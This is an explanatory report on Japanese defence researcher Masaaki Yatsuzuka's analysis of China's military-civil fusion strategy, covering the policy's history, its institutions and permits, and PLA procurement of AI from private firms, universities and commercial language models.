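# Masaaki Yatsuzuka on China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy and Military AI

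## What is military-civil fusion, and why does Yatsuzuka link it to China's AI plans?

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of tying the armed forces to the civilian economy, science and education so that each strengthens the other. Chinese Communist Party leader Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. The policy matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and universities, rather than arms makers, do most of the work on it, so an army that wants AI has to get it from them. Masaaki Yatsuzuka, a Japanese specialist on China, has written since 2019 about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the party's armed forces, is trying to do this.

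Yatsuzuka works at the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the research institute of Japan's Ministry of Defense. According to his NIDS staff page, *Masaaki Yatsuzuka*, he joined in 2016 and became a senior research fellow in 2021. He spent 2018–19 in the ministry's international policy division and 2022–23 as a visiting fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. He first wrote on this subject in an October 2019 NIDS commentary, *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*. He was lead author of the fullest treatment, the *China Security Report 2021* (NIDS, 2020). His article "PLA's Intelligentized Warfare: The Politics on China's Military Strategy" appeared in Japanese in October 2020 and in English in NIDS's *Security & Strategy* (2022). He has also written shorter pieces: *China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA* (2021);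 *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022), for the Australian institute's site The Strategist; and, in Japanese, *中国における「軍事の智能化」の現段階* (2025), on the present stage of AI in the Chinese military.

Yatsuzuka wrote the introduction and conclusions of the *China Security Report 2021* alone. He wrote the chapter on military-civil fusion with Iwamoto Hiroshi, a NIDS colleague, and Momma Rira wrote the chapter on China's ideas of future war. All three write as individual researchers and do not speak for the Japanese government.

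### Two directions, and how the balance between them moved

In the NIDS report, Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka count the armed forces and munitions companies as military. The civil side includes private firms, universities, research institutes and state-owned enterprises outside the arms business, so a "civilian" supplier in their sense may belong to the state.

Technology and work can move in either direction between the military and civilian sectors. Defence conversion (军转民) moves military technology, production and facilities into civilian use, as when a rocket start-up adapts the army's aerospace technology for commercial launches. Civilian participation in the defence industries (民参军), which matters more for military AI, lets private firms and other civilian bodies research and make military goods if the authorities approve them. The two categories overlap somewhat in the chapter, since Iwamoto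 and Yatsuzuka also count contracting out military supplies to private companies as conversion.

Their history of the policy starts in 1942, during the war against Japan, when Mao Zedong laid down that troops should help to develop the economy. After 1949 the new state let soldiers farm, fish, build and run transport, but kept them out of commerce for fear of corruption. In 1956 Mao wanted to cut the military's share of the state budget from 30% to around 20% and spend the difference on factories. Confrontation with the United States and the Soviet Union ended that plan, and early in the Cultural Revolution the PLA had 6.6 million personnel and defence took 26% of the budget. Deng Xiaoping, who thought a large war unlikely in the short term, put economic growth ahead of defence and pushed hard for conversion to civilian production. The army transferred surplus plant and people to the private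 sector and ran its own businesses, including hotels. Civilian goods rose from 8.2% of the defence industries' output in 1979 to 70% in 1989. Fraud and corruption spread through the PLA as its business activities grew.

The Gulf War of 1991 reversed the flow between China's military and civilian sectors. Under Jiang Zemin, the PLA adopted the goal of winning "local wars under high-tech conditions" in 1993. Two years later it adopted a policy of strengthening the military through science and technology, which meant drawing on civilian laboratories and firms. Hu Jintao's leadership began to use the term "military-civil fusion" in December 2005, at an enlarged meeting of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. Earlier slogans had mostly concerned reorganizing the defence authorities and raising their technical level, but Hu's version also covered private capital, education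 and personnel. Xi announced its promotion to a national strategy in March 2015 and made himself head of a new Central Commission to direct it in January 2017. The party added it to its constitution that October.

On this account, AI made an existing policy more urgent. The demand for civilian technology goes back to the electronics of the 1990s, and Hu's term predates the Chinese debate on AI warfare by more than a decade.

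Yatsuzuka wrote in The Strategist that China's leadership stopped using the phrase "military-civil fusion" in official documents in 2019 because of the reaction abroad. Xi also left it out of his report to the party congress in October 2022. Yatsuzuka does not see this as a retreat. In the 2022 report, Xi kept a related phrase, "integrated national strategic system and capacity", which had appeared alongside military-civil fusion in his 2017 report and also means removing barriers between commercial and defence industry. He also continued to call for the two sectors to share resources and production. This wording is decent evidence that the aim survived, but it cannot show whether the effort to achieve it grew or shrank.

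### Why Xi wanted it

Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka give two reasons for Xi's version of the policy. One is that the PLA still had an expensive modernization to pay for when China's economy had moved from high growth to low and the defence budget was growing more slowly. The NIDS chapter relies here on Jiang Luming, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, who warned that defence resources had become strained while the pressure on national security kept growing. Jiang also argued from history that great powers rise when they keep the economy and the military in harmony, and decline when they fail to do so for long. Fusion is supposed to ease the strain by handing the military's costly and inefficient functions to civilian suppliers.

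The financial strain was relative, since the government still raised the defence budget by 6.6% in 2020, when the pandemic led it to announce no growth target. The argument from money explains why Chinese planners wanted more for each yuan, but it does not imply that they were short of money. It would apply to boots and trucks as well as to software.

The other reason is that civilian firms and institutes develop many of the technologies, including AI, that are entering military use. China's defence white paper of July 2019 listed AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things as technologies that the military is using at a growing pace. All of these are dual-use, meaning that the same product serves civilian and military ends. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka conclude that the PLA needs a structure for quickly adopting inventions from a wide range of civilian bodies,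 including start-ups, because the traditional arms makers are too narrow a base.

They think one measure can serve both goals, since a private firm may supply a good dual-use product for less than an arms maker would charge. That seems plausible for a commercial drone or a cloud service. It is less obvious for frontier research, where the buyer has to pay for many failures and the goals of saving money and taking the lead may conflict. The two authors also see a use for fusion in the rivalry with Washington, because a China that makes its own core technologies, which whole fields depend on and which it has had to get from abroad, could keep building up its forces through a long confrontation. Xi called for this in October 2018, as friction with the United States grew.

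### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA expects future wars to take a form it calls intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), built on AI, networked sensors and unmanned systems. Yatsuzuka's 2019 commentary uses a definition by Li Minghai of the National Defense University, in which forces use intelligent weapons and matching methods over an internet-of-things network in every domain at once, from land, sea, air and space to the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive. The cognitive domain is what people perceive and decide. Wang Peng, vice chief of staff of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, argued that control of the cognitive domain would matter in such a war the way control of the sea and air does now, and that the PLA would have to bring AI into operations and training as well as weapons.

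PLA writers describe three stages of military development, which CISTEC (2025), a Japanese body concerned with security export controls, sets out in a survey that draws partly on Yatsuzuka's article. Mechanization replaced foot soldiers with tanks and armoured vehicles, informatization brought in information and communications technology, and intelligentization brings in AI. Each stage requires its own units, tactics and doctrine. Momma explains in the NIDS report that in informatized war, humans make the command decisions and the targets are mainly physical. In intelligentized war, machines infer the opponent's intentions and pass the result to commanders, and the targets include things without physical form, in networks and in minds.

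According to Yatsuzuka, the phrase began to appear in Chinese papers and newspapers around 2017, and discussion grew rapidly after Xi called that autumn for faster "military intelligentization" (军事智能化), the process of bringing AI and related technologies into the PLA's weapons, command, training and logistics. When the government wrote in the 2019 white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", Yatsuzuka took this as a sign of some consensus within the PLA that it should prepare. But he could not tell how clearly PLA thinkers distinguished intelligent warfare from informatized warfare, or how far they had got in deciding how to respond.

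The PLA is attracted by the idea of "overtaking at the bend" (弯道超车), a driving phrase for using a curve to pass a faster car. In his introduction to the NIDS report, Yatsuzuka uses it to describe how the PLA hopes to overtake the United States. The PLA is weaker overall, but it hopes that a change in the nature of war will let it get ahead by investing heavily in a few new fields instead of catching up in all the old ones. That opportunity may not exist, because the United States is going through the same change.

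Yatsuzuka made a similar point in 2019, when he wrote that China had so far followed trends set by the United States and Russia. As evidence, he pointed to Chinese writers' frequent references to foreign plans. For example, a commentator in the PLA's newspaper had warned about a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian military robotics plan. In 2025 he wrote that the PLA began to study intelligentization in earnest after the United States set out its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain a military edge through AI and other advanced technology. He refers readers to "PLA's Intelligentized Warfare" for how this view developed. He dates the American strategy to 2016, but the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says it was announced in November 2014. The earlier date doesn't change his order of events and, if anything, makes the Chinese response look slower.

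By 2025, however, he called the PLA a pioneer in the military use of AI and judged Chinese academic research in the field to be level with American research. But he also thought it too early to identify anything distinctively Chinese in the PLA's approach, which is quite consistent with the earlier remark about following.

### Game changer or aid to efficiency

Yatsuzuka (2025) contrasts two Chinese views of what AI will do for an army. Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, said in 2017 that AI would fundamentally change how the PLA organizes its units, fights, equips itself and generates combat power, and he used the image of the bend. A much more sober essay in the PLA's newspaper in February 2022 treats AI, along with technologies such as cloud computing and new materials, as a way to make individual tasks, equipment and decisions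 more rational and efficient. Yatsuzuka calls the first view AI as game changer and the second AI as enabler, and suggests that they differ partly because people who make strategy and people who run operations have different outlooks.

Yatsuzuka's explanation rests on only two texts, five years apart, and the contrast between them might reflect a cooling of early enthusiasm as much as a standing division between strategists and operators. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by the American research organization CNA, also found a continuing debate in China, though this doesn't confirm his explanation for it. It expected the PLA to adopt AI while still working out how to fight with it.

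What the PLA needs from military-civil fusion depends on whether AI is a game changer. If it is, the PLA needs the best AI that Chinese laboratories can produce, before the Americans have the equivalent. If AI mainly makes existing work cheaper and faster, ordinary commercial products are good enough for much of that work, and many average suppliers are more useful than a few exceptional ones.

Yatsuzuka noted in The Strategist that Xi changed his wording in his report to the 2022 congress. In 2017 Xi had spoken of accelerating intelligentization, but now he spoke of developing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. This was odd, since the PLA was supposed to have finished mechanizing by 2020. Yatsuzuka offered two possible explanations. Either some in the PLA were wary of pursuing AI before the basics were in place, or rival interests were fighting over the defence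 budget. He also thought the leadership had no operational doctrine for intelligentized war yet, because Xi was still asking for studies of its characteristics, although he did call specifically for unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

Others have read the same line the opposite way. The Hudson Institute's *Can China Build World Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence* took the addition of intelligentization to the older pair as evidence that the concept had won acceptance in national defence policy. Yatsuzuka later moved towards this view himself. In his 2025 commentary he compared the two congress reports again, counted more references to intelligentization in the later one, and concluded that Xi was giving it greater weight. Both observations can be true, as Xi may have said more about AI while promising less haste. But they show that party texts are open to very different readings,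 and much of what outsiders know about the PLA's intentions comes from such texts.

### The national plans

Yatsuzuka links fusion to AI through two civilian plans, because he reasons that military power in an intelligentized war depends on the whole country's science and technology. He and Iwamoto give far more space to one of them, Made in China 2025, an industrial programme from 2015. Its drafters called Chinese manufacturing large but not strong, and the government aimed to make China one of the world's manufacturing powers by 2025 and to put it in their top ranks by 2049. The plan's ten priority sectors include new information technology and robots, but AI is not a sector of its own.

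The figures Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka cite all concern dependence on foreign suppliers. The NIDS chapter gives a target for domestic sources to supply 40% of essential parts and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Marukawa Tomoo, an economist at the University of Tokyo, suspects that "domestic" here means Chinese companies and excludes foreign-owned factories in China. In the 2019 commentary, Yatsuzuka cites a target closer to AI from the programme's technology roadmap, which is for the home market to supply over 60% of core information equipment for intelligent systems by 2025. None of these targets is military, and Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka say they infer the connection with fusion. They reason that a stronger manufacturing base adds to national strength, and that home-made core technologies make the defence industry harder to cut off.

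The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. If Yatsuzuka reports it correctly, the plan directly links AI to military-civil fusion. By his account, the State Council wanted AI technology to be converted both ways between military and civilian use. It also wanted AI to support command and control, military simulation and defence equipment. He reads this as a strong intention to lead in applying advanced technology to military purposes.

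He covers all of that in one sentence, paraphrasing the plan without quoting it, and he and Iwamoto do not discuss it in the main text of their chapter a year later. He says that the State Council joined AI policy to military-civil fusion, but he does not show how large a part the military played in a plan for the whole economy. By contrast, a June 2020 article in War on the Rocks, an American online journal of defence and strategy, describes the 2017 strategy as a national plan that dealt broadly with AI's role in economic development, and says the Chinese military had been opaque about an AI strategy of its own.

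## Which institutions and rules carry the policy out?

China can move AI from civilian laboratories into the army only if generals, ministries, provincial governments and firms act together. Under Hu Jintao, nobody had enough authority to make them do so. Ministries and local governments ignored some of Hu's policies on military-civil fusion and carried out others piecemeal. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka take this explanation from Brian Lafferty's *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms* (2019), a chapter in an American book on Xi's military reforms. A department in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had apparently been responsible for coordination, but a division of a single ministry was too weak to coordinate a policy that covered the army and the whole of society.

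### From the Central Commission to the factory

Xi's remedy was the Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, the party body he has chaired since January 2017. It draws up the overall plan and coordinates policy for everyone below it. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka consider his chairmanship very important because Xi was centralizing power in himself and could use that power to support the commission. Its members include the vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission and, among the civilians, the finance minister and the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, which is responsible for the state's economic plans. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka reason that having these two civilians on the commission with the vice-chairmen allows the state to put large and flexible budgets into new military technology over many years.

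They don't name a project that received money this way. Elsa Kania's 2023 testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, offers partial support. She describes a national investment fund for military-civil fusion that the Ministry of Finance set up. She also mentions a fund that started in 2016, before the Central Commission existed, with a reported 30.2 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion). She warns that the sums announced don't necessarily match the sums invested.

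Below the Central Commission, two bodies under the Central Military Commission coordinate the policy on the military side. The Military-Civil Fusion Bureau was created in 2016 inside the Office for Strategic Planning, and the Science and Technology Commission promotes the newest weapons. On the government side, the MIIT department that struggled under Hu still spreads dual-use technology and sets common military and civilian standards. It works alongside the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which belongs to the same ministry and supervises defence companies.

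The provinces carry out the centre's decisions. By 2018, almost every province had a party committee for fusion, 20 provincial governments had announced fusion plans, and 23 provincial and municipal governments had set up bodies to guide the work. Inside firms, the party has committees and the PLA posts military representatives, who oversee contracts, check quality and take delivery of the goods.

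This chain is partly a reconstruction. The two authors hedge several of its links with "it is thought", and the only source they give for their organization chart is a military dictionary from 2000, which can't have covered bodies founded in 2016 and 2017. The division of labour they describe is also blurred. They say the fusion bureau drives civilian participation in the defence industries and SASTIND drives defence conversion, but SASTIND publishes lists for both. Their example of provincial committees at work comes from the Covid-19 outbreak, when the committees drew up guidelines for reopening companies and organized donations. This is good evidence that the committees existed and had staff, but it doesn't help much in judging whether they could get a university's algorithm into a weapon. Kania, who describes largely the same bodies, found it difficult to tell how well they coordinate.

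### The four permits

A private firm that wanted to supply weapons had to deal with the "four military industry permits" (军工四证). Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka write that the authorities established these permits around 2005, but in his 2021 commentary Yatsuzuka calls the events of 2005 a reform.

A firm needed an Equipment Manufacturing Unit Qualification to sign a purchase contract directly with the PLA. It needed a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate to take part in researching or making weapons and equipment, and a separate secrecy qualification if the work involved state secrets. A quality management certificate attested that it was capable of the work. By these definitions, a subcontractor could do without the Equipment Manufacturing Unit Qualification. The most sensitive weapons work was open only to state-owned enterprises.

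The 2015 reform sorted military goods into three categories by sensitivity:

- Makers of weapons and their equipment still needed all four permits.
- Makers of other equipment solely for military use always needed the manufacturing qualification and the quality certificate, but needed the production certificate and the secrecy qualification only for some items.
- Suppliers of civilian products to the military needed only the manufacturing qualification and the quality certificate.

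In 2017 the authorities cut the three categories to two and merged the manufacturing qualification with the quality certificate. Suppliers of civilian products then needed only the merged certificate, while weapons makers also needed secrecy clearance. The reform also opened research, development and manufacture of highly sensitive weapons to private companies. The requirements for an AI company presumably depend heavily on which category its product falls into. An ordinary commercial cloud service would seem to count as a civilian product, but missile guidance software would not.

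Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka cite a PLA Daily report of March 2016 as evidence that the reforms worked. By then more than 1,000 private companies held the research and production certificate, 127% more than at the end of 2010, which implies about 440 at that time. But the report appeared before the 2017 reform and only about six months after the 2015 one, so most of the increase probably came before either could have had much effect. The figure also counts licences, and a licensed firm may never win an order.

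### How the army finds suppliers

Firms with a permit also need to know what the army wants to buy. On 4 January 2015 the PLA's General Armament Department launched a website to tell them, the All-Army Weapons and Equipment Procurement Information Network (全军武器装备采购信息网). International Business Times' *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* reported that the site carries the army's equipment needs, purchasing policies, tender notices and lists of companies. The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission now runs it. Yatsuzuka treats this openness as a side effect of fusion, because the army has to publish some of its needs if it wants outside firms to bid.

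Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka assessed the service's progress by checking the 30 regional contact points on the site. As of 31 March 2020, 15 were officially open, seven were in trial operation, seven required reservations and one had a network outage. Most of the contact points were in cities and along the coast, with few in the west, although the smartphone version also showed western sub-centres. They concluded that the authorities were running the system while still building it. This test is unusually concrete for a field that relies heavily on official speeches, but it dates from the first months of the pandemic, which may explain some of the restrictions.

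The department also uses the site to look for inventions it hasn't asked for. Wang (2025) describes a grant programme called Huiyan (慧眼行动, roughly "keen eye") in *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a study of military-civil fusion and AI for Taiwan's defence research institute. About twice a year, universities, research institutes and private firms can propose technologies. The department pays up to 2 million yuan for an important idea that needs more development, and up to 10 million yuan for one that could be in military equipment within one to three years. Wang takes these terms from a 2021 notice, so the amounts may have changed.

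SASTIND has its own lists for matching technologies with new users. One kind covers military technologies that civilian firms could use, and the other covers civilian technologies and products that the military could use. For the second kind, SASTIND's regional offices and other local bodies collect candidates from companies and institutes and select the most advanced. The main fields in the 2018 lists included satellites, surveillance, cybersecurity, cloud computing, unmanned equipment and simulators. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka couldn't find the 2019 lists on the agency's website, so they pieced together the contents from local government sites and other sources. Those lists seem to have covered advanced materials, electronics, energy and environmental technology. They don't report a separate heading for AI in either year, though it would clearly fit under unmanned equipment and simulators.

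Some subsidies come through "model areas", for which the Central Commission adopted a plan in March 2018. About 30 regions had applied by around then. The areas are meant to use grants to attract companies into arms work and to let them share large research facilities that few could afford alone. Because the scheme was so new, NIDS can report only the applications and the hoped-for benefits.

### Military research and the DARPA comparison

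Xi also reorganized the PLA's own research, as Yatsuzuka describes in the 2021 commentary. The Science and Technology Commission took its present form in 2016, when the Central Military Commission separated it from the old General Armament Department. The Military Science Research Steering Committee followed in 2017 and directs research at the Academy of Military Science and the PLA's two main universities. The Central Military Commission has not published details of how the committee works. Yatsuzuka suggests that the Science and Technology Commission handles applied research for equipment, while the committee leads broader military research, including basic and theoretical work.

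In the same overhaul, the PLA merged 77 PLA and armed police institutes into 44, led by the Academy of Military Science. Yatsuzuka takes these numbers from the 2019 defence white paper. He calls the bodies research institutes, but the total may well include teaching colleges, since he gives it together with the restructuring of the two universities. Xi wanted the academy to combine military theory and military technology in its projects, and it has since recruited many more civilian researchers.

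Press reports in 2017 described the Steering Committee as a copy of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US agency that funds high-risk military technology. Yatsuzuka doubts that the two are very similar. He cites a 2018 book by Yu Chuanxin, head of the academy's centre for research on military-civil fusion, and Liu Zhiwei. They wanted China to learn from DARPA without copying it exactly, because they thought the agency had trouble reconciling the demands of different services and passing its technology on. Yatsuzuka also could not tell whether people move between the committee and the private sector as freely as they do at DARPA, which recruits its project managers openly. If the committee does follow DARPA, he thinks it may also finance and run projects, which goes beyond its published task.

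A few months earlier, in the NIDS report, he and Iwamoto had instead compared the Science and Technology Commission to DARPA. He doesn't explain the change. Both texts cite South China Morning Post coverage from the last week of July 2017, and the headline he cites in 2021 is about an agency the military had just set up. That fits a committee founded in 2017 better than a commission founded in 2016, so the later version is probably right. Either way, the two texts together don't show that China has two equivalents of DARPA.

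The Science and Technology Commission has a unit with a clearer American model. According to Kania, the commission launched a "rapid response" group in Shenzhen in 2017, probably inspired by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The group has since opened branches in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi. It issues calls for solutions and runs competitions, usually with short deadlines, and has supported work on drone swarms. This small unit may matter more than the larger bodies above it for bringing commercial AI into the PLA.

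### The institutions since 2020

Later documents support Yatsuzuka's remark that the leadership dropped the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2019. The South China Morning Post noted in 2020 that the premier's annual work report omitted the phrase that year, after including it every year from 2014. In *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (The Diplomat, 2026), Ryan Martinson found no mention of it in the Five-Year Plan outlines of March 2021 and March 2026 either. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, supports Yatsuzuka's explanation for the change. She recalled in The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) that Washington had deliberately talked about the policy more and "made it radioactive."

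Xi's wording in 2022 is only part of the evidence that the policy outlived the phrase. Kania quotes a passage in the 2021 plan that promises closer military-civil collaboration in science and joint planning in fields including AI. The party's constitution, as revised in 2022, still lists military-civil fusion among its strategies. When Xi spoke to military delegates in March 2025, he returned to much the same questions about fusion as in 2019, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions* (2025).

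The Central Commission also seems to have survived. Martinson found references to its office up to 2022 and shows that provincial commissions were active later, with Shandong's still operating in 2025. Shao Xinyu reportedly became executive deputy director of the central office in April 2025. Martinson also found that Guangdong promised a separate five-year plan for fusion in an appendix to its January 2021 plan, but never released it. He infers that there is almost certainly a secret national plan too. That is plausible, but the surviving offices and one unpublished provincial plan don't show how much the commission still decides. SASTIND still exists, since Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints new officials* (2025) recorded the removal of one of its deputy heads.

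CCAS's *China's Emerging Military Leadership* (2026), a set of officer biographies from India, describes the purge of Zhang Youxia and He Weidong, both vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. If they still held the seats on the Central Commission that NIDS lists for them, that body has lost two of its senior military members. In July 2023, the department that runs the procurement website began investigating leaks of project information and help for favoured bidders, according to South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*. Li Shangfu, who headed the department from 2017 to 2022, lost his post as defence minister that October.

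The state has made it easier for private firms to enter the arms market since 2015, but it has also tightened the rules on bidding. Researchers cited by SecurityWeek, a cybersecurity news site, link a rise in penalties against private security firms to 2024 regulations on competitive bidding for military equipment. Wang notes that Huaru Technology, which makes military simulation and AI products, also received a three-year ban from PLA procurement in 2024 for breaking bidding rules.

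Outsiders could still read many procurement notices in the mid-2020s. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) draws on a Georgetown University project that examined thousands of openly published PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The data company WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Neither collection shows whether readers abroad can open the official website in 2026. Even when the site launched, the link failed for the American outlet Military.com, which reported in *China Launches Weapons Acquisition Website* (2015) that only a cached copy worked.

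## What do private firms, universities and civilian researchers add to military AI?

Simpler permits and a procurement website help the PLA only if civilians can offer something state arms makers cannot. In his 2021 commentary, Yatsuzuka repeats the point he made with Iwamoto that the arms industry is narrow, and describes the PLA and its state-owned suppliers as a closed system that will struggle to innovate. He cites a 2020 book by Wu Mingxi to report a view within the PLA that weapons development must become more open and less hierarchical to keep up with changing military needs. Yatsuzuka calls the remedy "open innovation", a business term for drawing on ideas and resources from outside an organization.

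Yatsuzuka's main evidence is research spending. He calculates from the *China Statistical Yearbook 2020* that the private sector funds a little under 80% of Chinese research and development. That share is probably too high, because the yearbook counts money from state-owned companies as enterprise funding, not government funding. Huawei, the telecommunications company, spent about 2.4 trillion yen (roughly $22 billion) on research in 2019. Neither figure is specific to AI. They make it plausible that a military that ignored companies would miss most of the country's research, but they don't show what it gains by working with them.

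### The contracts of 2020

In January 2025, Yatsuzuka drew on a study of what the PLA buys, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers collected 66,207 procurement records from April to November 2020, published by PLA units and state-owned defence companies. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts already awarded. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 hits. After they removed 180 that had little to do with AI, 343 remained, or 1.9% of the public contracts.

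The researchers identified 273 suppliers, none of which had more than four contracts. Of these suppliers, 60.8% were private companies, 24.5% subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, 8.8% universities and 2.2% institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organization. Yatsuzuka reports these figures accurately, but he describes the 24.5% as state defence firms, although the category also includes subsidiaries of other state holding companies.

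The buyers were much more concentrated. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of missiles and spacecraft, awarded 82 of the contracts. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's force for space, cyber and electronic warfare, awarded 65, the Ground Force 58 and the Navy 51. Yatsuzuka infers that military AI is furthest along in space and cyber. But because CASC is itself a state arms maker, a start-up that sells to it joins the old system as a subcontractor, which is a more modest opening than the one he describes.

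Yatsuzuka (2025) infers from the spread of suppliers that civilian participation may have encouraged start-ups to form and to enter arms work, and that it may be helping to build an "innovation ecosystem" for military AI.

A count of suppliers is weak evidence for this, because a reseller counts as much as a laboratory. Fedasiuk and colleagues found a value for 205 of the contracts, and the average was only $240,000. The largest was $3 million, for a drone data platform, and the smallest was $1,300, for an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm. Most of the private suppliers had fewer than 50 employees, unlike Huawei. Some mainly sold other companies' technology. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which won a contract to supply CASC with intelligent sensor equipment, distributes American and Japanese instruments. Others fit Yatsuzuka's picture better, such as 4Paradigm, one of China's largest business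 AI companies, which won a Ground Force contract for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions.

The suppliers' founding dates also fit poorly with Yatsuzuka's argument. Only 63 of the 166 private suppliers were founded in 2015 or later, so most existed before Xi made fusion a national strategy, though the policy may still have drawn older firms into arms work. About a quarter of all the procurement records were confidential or secret. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's largest AI programmes are probably classified, and established state firms presumably do best in those.

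### The contracts of 2023 and 2024

A later CSET study is a better test because it compares how much money each kind of supplier received. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 contract winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two. If a subsidiary named its parent, they credited its contracts to the parent. They sorted these suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

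| Kind of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the money. The 63% figure is rough because about a fifth of the companies' contracts and over a third of the research institutions' contracts had no published value.

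In McFaul and colleagues' sample, the state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts. The most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech and language company iFlytek Digital, won 20. CETC had only four in the 2020 data. The later sample is far larger, but CETC's count may also be higher because McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies. If so, Yatsuzuka's observation that no large company dominates partly reflects how the earlier study counted contracts.

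The founding dates give some support to Yatsuzuka's idea that the policy encouraged start-ups, since 73 of the nontraditional vendors were founded from 2015 to 2017. But China's civilian technology sector was growing fast in those years anyway, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion is responsible. They also found that all three kinds of supplier won 61% to 63% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for. That suggests private bidders are serious competitors, but each notice lists only the three strongest bids, so many failed bids are missing.

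Sichuan Tengden, one of the firms in the study, shows more clearly than the totals what civilian participation can add. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. The company still owed its expertise and much of its capital to the state. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. The TB-001 also appears in Yatsuzuka's 2025 commentary, in a chart of Chinese drones that Japan has tracked over the East China Sea, though he doesn't name its maker.

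The evidence supports Yatsuzuka's claim that the supplier base is broad, but his further claim that the policy is producing an ecosystem for innovation is still a guess. State groups still get the big contracts, and the PLA would also sign many small ones if it were mostly buying useful commercial products.

### Commercial language models

The PLA has since taken an interest in civilian large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the investigation's procurement records. In October 2024, the PLA asked for models from the Beijing company Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026, it sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen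 for a command system. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek.

These records support Yatsuzuka's view that the PLA needs what private companies make. They provide much less evidence about whether the companies are taking part. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. The PLA can hire a contractor to install such a model without the developer's help or knowledge, and the permits that Yatsuzuka describes would not apply to the developer. The PLA can therefore benefit from open innovation without the participation of the civilian firm that developed the model.

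The committees have stronger evidence of contact for Zhipu. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Some of the commercial AI that the PLA draws on is American. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic systems. This fits Yatsuzuka's case for looking outside the arms industry, but not the hope that Chinese firms alone can meet the PLA's needs.

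### Universities and top researchers

Yatsuzuka cites a tracker run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) as evidence that Chinese AI research has caught up with American research. ASPI compared countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers from 2018 to 2022. Of ten fields in AI, computing and communications, China led in seven and the United States in three. He adds that highly cited papers are not direct evidence of military use.

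The contract data do show some of that research reaching the army. McFaul and colleagues count 423 contracts awarded to research institutions. Just under half went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry. Most of the rest went to civilian universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although ASPI rates it as low risk in its tracker of universities' defence links.

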